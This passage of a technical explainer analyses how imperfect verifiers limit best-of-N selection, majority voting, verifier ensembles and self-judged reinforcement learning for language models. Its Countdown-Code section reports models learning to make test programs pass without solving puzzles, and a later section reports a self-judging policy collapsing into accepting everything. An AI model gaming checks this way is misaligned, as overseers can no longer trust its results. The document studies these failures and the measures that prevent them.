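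success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so success can never exceed a/s.

The verifier from the earlier audit has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. At a solve rate of 20%, a is 0.18, s is 0.26 and the ceiling is 69%. The table compares it with the very strict verifier from the section on filtering, which has a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.01. If a verifier rejects every response, the system returns nothing, and this counts as a failure.

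| Samples | Coverage | No verifier, random choice | Audited verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 18% | 6% |
| 4 | 59% | 20% | 48% | 22% |
| 16 | 97% | 20% | 69% | 60% |
| 64 | 100% | 20% | 69% | 87% |

At least one of 16 samples is almost always correct, but selecting with the audited verifier yields a correct response only 69% of the time, and increasing the number of samples to 64 doesn't improve this. Selecting with the strict verifier does much worse when there are few samples, because it often rejects them all, but can reach at most 88%. With a single sample, using either verifier is worse than using none.

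Iyengar found the same pattern with software agents that fix bugs, using a language model to judge their fixes. With one attempt per bug, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more.

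Under this rule, every accepted response is equally likely to be right, so a system can stop at the first one. The audited verifier accepts its first response after an average of 1/s samples, or about four. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping early gave about the same success with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on problems still without an accepted program raised success by an average of 0.56 points.

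The formula applies to a single prompt, so using it with a solve rate averaged over many prompts gives misleading results. Llama-3-8B solves the MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that solve rate, ten samples would give a coverage of 96%. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A developer therefore has to estimate success for each prompt and then average the results.

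Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. Adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B on MATH would raise success by 5 points if their failures were unrelated, but Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 points.

### When wrong answers have a cost

A wrong answer can do damage, while a system that returns nothing leaves the user to try something else. Drawing more samples reduces the number of empty results, but replaces some of them with wrong answers, especially on hard prompts. Suppose a system uses the audited verifier, and its solve rate is 60% on half of its prompts and 2% on the other half.

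| Samples | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 7% | 65% | 21 points |
| 4 | 48% | 20% | 32% | 28 points |
| 16 | 53% | 40% | 7% | 13 points |

Going from four samples to 16 adds 5 points of right answers and 20 points of wrong ones. After four samples, the system has already solved most of the easier prompts it can, so the extra samples mainly give the verifier more chances to accept wrong answers to hard prompts. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the best number of samples is three. If the penalty is four times the reward, a single sample barely breaks even and every further sample makes the result worse.

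Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on programming problems. They used the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and much larger sets of tests to judge whether the programs were actually correct. The models are long outdated, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to newer models too.

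A larger share of the accepted programs was wrong when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, the share of correct programs among those that passed the original tests was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so even unlimited samples wouldn't let them match one attempt by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that tests catch a smaller share of a strong model's wrong programs, because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs that more of them still pass.

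To study the effect of errors, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, with no penalty for computation. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning it was better not to use the weak model at all. Most problems in the benchmark were either easy or very hard for a given model, as in the table above, so later attempts went mainly to problems where false positives were likely. At low penalties, some models could use many more attempts.

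Incorrect programs that passed the tests followed instructions about naming, comments and length less often than correct ones. A system that selects by tests alone may therefore return code that is worse in ways the tests don't check.

### Why the top scores matter most

If the system returns the highest-scoring response, the accuracy it can reach is limited by the fraction of top-scoring responses that are correct, because the chosen response comes from an ever smaller group at the top of the score range as the number of sampled responses grows.

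Suppose two verifiers score each response as high, medium or low, and the system breaks ties at random. The verifiers score correct responses the same way but differ on wrong ones.

| Score | Right responses, both verifiers | Wrong responses, verifier A | Wrong responses, verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 1% | 8% |
| Medium | 60% | 9% | 2% |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 90% |

If medium and high scores count as accepted, both verifiers have a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, so an audit at that threshold would show no difference between them. The next table shows how often the highest-score rule returns a correct response at a solve rate of 20%.

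| Samples | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 51% | 46% |
| 16 | 79% | 52% |
| 64 | 88% | 48% |

A random choice among accepted responses would succeed 69% of the time. The rule ends up well above that with A and well below it with B, where going from 16 samples to 64 lowers success. Cobbe and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that their results got worse beyond 400 solutions per problem.

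Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out the general theory. It uses the verifier's *ROC curve*, which plots TPR against FPR as the acceptance threshold moves from very strict to very lenient. For a given prompt, the solve rate and this curve fully determine how best-of-N performs. If m is the slope of the curve at its start, where the threshold is strictest, success approaches

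m × p / (m × p + 1 − p)

The slope m is the ratio of TPR to FPR among the very highest scores. It is 30 for A (0.30/0.01) and 3.75 for B (0.30/0.08), which gives the limits of 88% and 48%. If the strictest threshold accepts some right responses and no wrong ones, the limit is 100%.

The gain from the first few samples depends instead on the area under the whole curve, which is the chance that a right response scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. Going from one sample to two raises success by p × (1 − p) × (2 × area − 1). The area is 0.91 for A and 0.88 for B, so the gain is 13 points for A and 12 for B. A developer who tried two samples, or compared the verifiers by area, a popular measure, would see almost no difference between them.

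Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Unless the developer knows something else about the curve, results with a few samples are compatible with eventual success anywhere from 0% to 100%. If a higher score always means that a response is more likely to be right, more samples never hurt, but the developer still can't use the early results to predict the size of the improvement.

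In experiments, models from the Qwen3 and Llama families solved problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, and others scored each solution from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged five scores per solution to reduce ties. For a few questions they sampled 1,000 solutions, and the theory closely predicted the measured accuracy. On the full GSM8K test, a 4-billion-parameter verifier and a 32-billion-parameter one performed equally well with few samples but differed with more. It is therefore safest to choose a verifier by testing it with as many samples as the system will use.

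They also compared best-of-N with sampling until a response reaches a fixed score. At the same average number of samples, stopping at a fixed score gave better results because it uses few samples on prompts where a good response comes early. The advantage disappeared with large numbers of samples. Best-of-N is easier to run, since the developer knows the number of samples in advance and can generate all the responses at once.

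### Asking several verifiers

An obvious remedy for a weak judge is to ask more judges and take a majority vote on each response. Whether this helps depends on which responses they agree on, because a vote amplifies whatever most of them believe. Iyengar derives an exact condition. Using k judge calls instead of one lowers the ceiling if

FPR with k calls / FPR with one call > TPR with k calls / TPR with one call

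In other words, it hurts if voting increases the acceptance of wrong responses by a larger factor than that of right ones.

Iyengar tested this with solutions by Llama-3.1-70B and eight LLM judges, drawing a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, where many wrong answers fool most of the judges, going from one call to nine raised the TPR from 0.931 to 0.955 and the FPR from 0.507 to 0.534. The FPR rose proportionally more than the TPR (5.2% against 2.6%), so the condition holds. But the effect is small. At a solve rate of 20%, the ceiling would fall from 31.5% to 30.9%, and measured success changed by at most 0.3 points.

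On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the extra calls increased the acceptance of right answers by 7% and reduced the acceptance of wrong ones by 25%. Success rose by 1.2 points with four solutions per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

A plain majority also treats every verifier as equally good. Weaver, a method from Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, gives more weight to the better ones. It combines 33 judges and reward models in four steps:

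1. Turn every score into an accept or reject verdict and drop the verifiers that carry little information.
2. Use a few labelled questions, about 1% of the total, to estimate the share p of responses that are right.
3. Estimate each verifier's TPR and FPR from how often it agrees with the others.
4. Calculate the probability that each response is right, given all the verdicts, and return the most probable one.

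The third step needs no labels. If the errors of verifiers i and j are unrelated, the chance that both accept a response is

TPRᵢ × TPRⱼ × p + FPRᵢ × FPRⱼ × (1 − p)

The developer can count how often each pair of verifiers agrees. Thirty-three verifiers form 528 pairs but have only 66 unknown rates, so a program can search for the rates that best fit the counts.

The table shows results with 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B.

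| Selection | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 78.0% | 42.9% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 71.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 90.2% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.0% |

The unweighted average did worse than the first response on two of the three tests, while Weaver closed most of the gap between the first response and coverage. Part of the coverage on GPQA and MMLU Pro comes from lucky guesses, since both are multiple-choice tests.

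The method assumes that judges' errors are unrelated, but judges often share mistakes, as the section on measuring errors showed. It can overrate two judges that accept the same wrong answers, because they agree just as often as two good ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added verifiers, which they attribute to shared errors on hard questions.

Iyengar also found that Weaver's scores work better on some benchmarks than on others. On MATH-500, the response with the highest score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On 646 GPQA questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than with a single judge call. The table's 72.1% covers only the smaller Diamond subset, so the two GPQA figures aren't directly comparable. These results are reason enough to test a combined score on the task at hand.

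Running 33 verifiers on 100 responses takes far more computation than generating them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification computation by 99.97%. Total computation, including generating the responses, fell by about 97%.

### Dividing compute between solutions and checks

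Comparisons between a verifier and a majority vote often give both the same number of solutions and ignore the cost of checking them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, gave both the same amount of computation instead. Their verifier was a language model that wrote out an analysis of each solution before its verdict, and the system averaged several such checks per solution. With S solutions and V checks of each, the cost is

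S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifier wrote checks up to twice as long as the solutions, so λ is 2. With 32 checks, each solution costs as much as 65 unchecked ones. The budget for a vote among 256 solutions pays for fewer than four checked ones.

| Model and test | Compute needed to match voting | Best gain over voting | Compute needed for that gain |
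|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

Voting was better at small budgets in every case. It stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and checks became worthwhile only after that point. They helped most on hard problems, with relative gains of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. The tests were small, with 128 problems for MATH, so the differences of a few percent are uncertain.

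A better verifier can reach the same accuracy with less computation. The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less than the same model without fine-tuning. The amount of computation also depends on the kind of verifier. One that outputs only a score, as in the study by Montgomery and colleagues, doesn't have to write an analysis, so it can be worthwhile at much smaller compute budgets.

When solutions were checked, the best number of solutions to generate grew roughly with the compute budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew roughly with the budget to the power 0.39. Ten times the budget should therefore multiply the best number of solutions by about 3.7 and the best number of checks per solution by about 2.5.

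Such rules don't carry over to every setting. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, instead starts from a labelled *pilot*, a sample of typical prompts with several responses each. It works in three steps:

1. Label the responses, run the verifier on them, and estimate how solve rates and error rates vary across prompts.
2. Use the success formula, or its counterpart for the highest-score rule, to predict the result of every affordable combination of model, number of samples and number of judge calls.
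3. Choose the combination with the highest prediction.

Iyengar ran pilots on half of each benchmark's questions and tested the plans on the other half. The table shows how many points each approach's success rate fell below that of the best choice in hindsight, when each judge call took as much compute as generating a solution.

| Approach | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
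| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one judge call | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Across all of Iyengar's tests, SPLIT stayed within about 0.8 points of the best choice, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on at least one test. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because small budgets didn't cover even one sample from it. The rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues lost as much for the same reason, but they had not proposed it for choosing between models.

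SPLIT only has to rank the options correctly, and it is worse at predicting the success rate. For the highest-score rule on software tasks, a simple curve fitted to the pilot made better predictions. SPLIT also depends on a pilot that resembles later use. When Iyengar used only the oldest agents in a collection as a small pilot, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer ones.

### Choosing a reply that meets the constraints

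When an instruction has hard constraints, a system can generate replies until one passes checks run by code. But the system then accepts any reply that passes, including one that says almost nothing, and such replies are often the most likely to pass.

Suppose 10% of a model's replies to a complaint are nearly empty, such as "Sorry about order 4471", and always meet the constraints. The other 90% answer the complaint properly but meet the constraints only 20% of the time. Of 100 replies, 10 nearly empty ones and 18 proper ones pass, so the first reply to pass is nearly empty 36% of the time. That share would be higher for a model that had learned during training to meet constraints at the expense of its answers.

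The remedy is to collect several replies that pass and then choose the one that best answers the request:

```python
def select(request, checks, quality, wanted=3, max_tries=16):
    passing = []
    for _ in range(max_tries):
        reply = generate(request)
        if all(check(reply) for check in checks):
            passing.append(reply)
        if len(passing) == wanted:
            break
    return max(passing, key=quality, default=None)
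```

Here `generate` calls the model, and `quality` is a reward model or judge that scores how well a reply deals with the request. Collecting three passing replies instead of one reduces the chance that all of them are nearly empty from 36% to under 5%. The system needs about 11 samples on average to find three passing replies, compared with about four to find one.

Checking the constraints before comparing quality scores prevents an excellent reply that is 30 words too long from beating a good one that obeys the limit. This could happen if the system added the quality score to the share of constraints met. If no reply passes, the function returns nothing, and the developer has to decide whether to tell the user or to show the reply that breaks the least important constraint.

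With soft constraints, the judge's errors again limit how accurate selection can be. If 20% of a model's replies follow an instruction, the error rates that Su and colleagues measured imply that, even with unlimited samples, at most 24% of selected replies would follow it when a single judge assesses the whole instruction, which is barely better than choosing at random. Checking each constraint separately would raise the limit to 82%.

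Sometimes a verifier can check particular claims in a reply even though none can judge the whole reply. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, propose choosing the checks that best separate the leading candidate replies, since one check can support some candidates and count against others. In an ideal case with 64 candidates that differ on six yes-or-no claims, checking the six claims identifies the right candidate, while checking whole candidates takes 60 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. They tested the method on questions about medical images, where it improved selection only if the checks were reliable and a right answer was among the candidates.

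Few studies have measured how well selecting from several responses works for instructions. The clearest result comes from Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They wrote ten versions of each of IFEval's 541 prompts, for example by rephrasing the request or changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", and counted a prompt as passed only if the model passed all ten versions. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts but only about 78% on this measure.

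Dong and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy, including further training. Generating several responses and rejecting bad ones worked best, lifting Qwen3-4B above Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest open model in their comparison. Resampling probably has such a large effect because the measure requires a model to pass every version of a prompt. A model that passes each version 90% of the time passes all ten only 35% of the time, if its failures are independent. With up to three attempts at each version and a perfect checker, that rises to 99%. Real gains are smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same prompts.

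The benchmark measures only whether replies meet the constraints, so a nearly empty reply could count as a success. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) comes closer to the two-part selection described above. It adds hard-constraint checks to a reward model, and the combination selected better responses than the reward model alone on IFEval and a second instruction benchmark, CELLO. A study would have to report both constraint compliance and answer quality for the same selected replies to show whether selection preserves quality.

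## Using one verifier at several stages or letting a model check itself

The verifier from the audit example accepts 180 of 200 right responses and 80 of 800 wrong ones, so 69% of the responses it accepts are right. If the developer runs the same verifier on the accepted responses again and it makes the same decisions, all 260 pass and precision stays at 69%. A different verifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would pass 162 of the 180 right responses and only 8 of the 80 wrong ones, raising precision to 95%.

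Most pairs of verifiers fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the second verifier accepts a wrong response that fooled the first with probability

FPR + ρ × (1 − FPR)

The same formula with TPR in place of FPR applies to right responses.

| Second verifier | Right responses left | Wrong responses left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mistakes (ρ = 1) | 180 | 80 | 69% |
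| Related mistakes (ρ = 0.39) | 169 | 36 | 82% |
| Independent mistakes (ρ = 0) | 162 | 8 | 95% |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Kohli found between LLM judges, though on a different task. Running one judge several times helps less than adding a different judge, because repetition removes only the mistakes that vary between runs.

### One checker for a whole project

When a project uses one checker to filter training data, reward the model, select outputs and evaluate results, the same mistakes can do damage at all four stages. The filter lets wrong examples into the training set, and the reward then makes similar responses more common. If training doubled the number of right responses per 1,000 but also raised the number of accepted wrong ones from 80 to 300, an evaluation with the same checker would count all 300 as right.

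| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right responses | 200 | 400 |
| Right responses accepted | 180 | 360 |
| Wrong responses accepted | 80 | 300 |
| Accuracy according to the checker | 26% | 66% |
| True accuracy | 20% | 40% |
| Precision when selecting | 69% | 55% |

The model has improved by 20 points, but its score from the checker has risen by 40. The checker has also become worse at selecting responses. Correcting the score with the error rates from the original audit would move it further from the true accuracy, to 70%, because the FPR has risen from 0.10 to 0.50.

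### Cheating learned from filtered examples

In the *Countdown-Code* experiment described earlier, Khalifa and colleagues used the same check to filter training data and to reward the model. A test program checks the model's formula for the Countdown number puzzle, but a model can also get the program to pass without solving the puzzle. To detect this, the researchers compared each formula with the original puzzle. They did not use this second check in the reward.

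OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 16,000 solutions, and the 15,599 that passed the test program were kept. The model occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2% of the solutions that passed, or roughly 190, contained such cheating. The filter's precision was therefore almost 99%.

That was still enough to make two of six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheat on most puzzles once the same test program supplied the reward. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated after the same training, so the examples don't affect every model equally.

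In another test, the researchers kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share of examples that showed cheating. Three smaller models began to cheat sooner with 10% or 20% than with 5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share changed only the timing; the model ended up cheating on about 80% of puzzles in every case.

Using a different check at just one stage was enough to prevent most cheating. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning but kept the same reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. No other remedy they tried did better. Penalising cheating during reinforcement learning also worked fairly well, while telling the model not to cheat reduced the number of puzzles it solved.

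Without such remedies, the cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HumanEval programs that passed the visible tests, the share that an LLM judge labeled as cheating rose from 3% before fine-tuning to 38% after reinforcement learning. The judge's labels agreed moderately to well with people's.

### Majority votes as rewards

Errors overlap most when a model judges its own responses. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses majority voting, described earlier as a way to select answers, to set rewards. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and the most common answer becomes the reference. Responses that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers.

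| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500, before and after | GPQA Diamond, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9%, 40.2% | 46.7%, 83.4% | 29.1%, 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6%, 10.0% | 48.6%, 63.7% | 30.8%, 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning mode | 26.9%, 46.7% | 82.3%, 89.3% | 48.1%, 53.0% |

Some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Memorised test problems may also have helped the Qwen2.5-Math models.

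When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, each response was rewarded if it matched the model's most common answer to that question. Only 37% of those answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong response is still correctly rejected when it differs from a wrong common answer. Suppose the right answer is 20, and ten responses give 12 twice, 20 once and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 12. It wrongly rewards two responses and wrongly rejects one, but correctly rejects the other seven, so seven of the ten rewards are right. On AIME 2024, the most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of responses, so when it was wrong, most other wrong answers didn't match it.

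This high reward accuracy is a weak measure of the training signal, though Zuo and colleagues treat it as a main reason why the method works. In the example, the vote rejects the only right response and accepts two of the nine wrong ones, which gives a J of −0.22. Training on that question therefore favours the wrong answer, 12. A verifier that rejected everything would have been right on nine of the ten responses but taught the model nothing. The useful signal comes from questions on which the majority is right.

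A majority vote can also go wrong by chance. If 55% of a model's responses are right and the rest share one wrong answer, a vote among nine responses picks the right answer only 62% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for not adapting to differences in the vote's reliability between prompts.

### Why the gains don't last

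*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that majority-vote rewards mainly strengthen the model's existing preferences. Training to the optimum on one vote would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If that factor is 2, a majority answer with a probability of 40% rises to 57% after one round of voting and training, 73% after two and 84% after three, whether it is right or wrong. If the majority answer never changes, the model ends up always giving it.

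The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems, once with majority votes and once with true answers. Voting did as well or better at first, but later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. Better training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable ones lasted only about 1,000 steps.

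The model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour much. This helps explain the good results in *TTRL*, which trained on small test sets.

They also selected 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on these still improved accuracy on two competition tests, so correct labels can't explain the whole gain. As with random rewards, the model may have learned the answer format or started using a good method more often.

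### Models that judge their own solutions

Instead of counting votes, a developer can ask the model to judge each response. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used this to filter training data without reference answers. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each question.
2. It infers the question from each solution and checks whether this matches the original question.
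3. It checks the solution's facts and logic, then whether the answer is correct.
4. It repeats each of these three checks five times. Solutions that pass every time become fine-tuning examples.

This rule removes many solutions. If each of the 15 verdicts on a correct solution had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, only 46% of correct solutions would pass. A wrong solution that the model always judges correct would still pass.

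The table shows average gains in points on two tests per subject.

| Model | Math | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The 16.7-point gain in math that the paper's abstract reports for Qwen3-4B is the sum of the gains on the two tests, and the average gain is 8.4 points. A simpler filter that checked only whether the solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points. In programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse.

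Lee and Liang also used the same checks to select answers at test time. Qwen3-4B scored 68.0% on AIME 2026 this way, using up to 168 model calls per problem. The fine-tuned model scored 69.3% with one call. Filtering the training data is therefore a better use of these checks for a system that will answer many questions.

The method remained stable partly because the model judged all the solutions before it was fine-tuned, and there was only one round, so the judge couldn't become more lenient as the policy changed. The process also had some outside checking, because the researchers used benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

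### When the judge changes with the policy

Dash and colleagues tested a judge that does change during training. Their policy judged its own responses against checklists during reinforcement learning, so each update changed both its writing and its judging. Such a model can earn more reward by writing better responses or by accepting worse ones. After 400 steps, the policy's IFEval score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. The judge had come to accept nearly everything, which they call *always-yes collapse*.

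When the judge was an unchanged copy of the starting model, the policy did not improve, but it did not get much worse either, so the large drop came from training the judge and the policy together.

The researchers added four safeguards to prevent the collapse. They trained the model as a judge on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. They also took several votes on each checklist item and penalised "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed at least one item.

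| Safeguards | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Known labels, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| Known labels, three votes, weak penalty | 75.6% |
| Same, with recent responses | 76.3% |
| Same, with eight votes | 77.0% |

The best version gained 3.1 points. Separate, larger judges had raised the score to 84% or 85%, although those runs lasted 500 steps. The method also still depends on outside information because it uses known labels.

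Self-judging works better when checking is much easier than solving. In a study by He and colleagues, two small Qwen models judged their own answers to arithmetic puzzles like those in *Countdown-Code*. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200 but then recovered, while accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The version without instruction tuning improved with only one of the two judging prompts tested. Code can check these puzzles perfectly, so the result is mainly useful as evidence about tasks that are easy to check but have no such code.

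### How much outside checking is enough

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines majority voting with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. The system tries to prove only the answer that wins the vote, which takes much less computation than checking every different answer. If the proof succeeds, responses with that answer get a reward of 1.

A failed proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong, since the system may have translated the question badly or missed a valid proof. When a proof fails, the method penalises the majority answer and favours the more common of the remaining answers. The table shows the rewards for eight responses with the penalty set to 1.

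| Answer | Responses | Reward with a proof | Reward without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −0.25 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When there is no proof, the rewards add up to zero, so the model can keep learning without reinforcing an unproved majority answer. But if A is right and the proof fails, the update favours B, which nobody has checked.

Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers. They also report 84.5% precision for the proof system. Lean checks proofs reliably, but the formal statement being proved may not match the original question.

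Even a weak outside check can help if the developer uses it to weight votes rather than to discard responses. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to correct popular wrong answers, whose share of the vote would otherwise grow from round to round. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the responses the tool accepted were right. Giving those responses more weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding the responses the tool rejected made results worse.

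Developers can also obtain true answers for some questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that picks the questions for which a true answer should help most and uses majority votes for the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose the problems, but not when the same number were chosen at random.

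The choice of which questions get true answers matters. If the majority answer is wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions, getting true answers for 200 questions chosen at random would correct about 60 errors. If the majority were wrong on three quarters of those 200 questions, the true answers would correct 150.

### A separate verifier for evaluation

A developer who has only one independent check should keep it for evaluation. If it is also used in training, a rising score may only show that the model has learned to satisfy it. Khalifa and colleagues could see that their models were exploiting the reward because they had kept the true check out of it.

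The evaluation verifier should make different mistakes from the training verifier. For math, a second program doesn't help with a wrong reference answer if both programs use that answer. For instructions, a second judge may miss the same violations as the first. The developer also shouldn't use the final evaluation to choose between versions of the model, because the chosen version may be the one that benefits most from the evaluation's mistakes.

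A small set of human labels is often enough to catch a serious problem. In the earlier example, the checker's estimate of the trained model's accuracy was 66%, but the true accuracy was 40%. If people labelled 100 randomly chosen responses and found 40 right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 50%, well below the checker's estimate.
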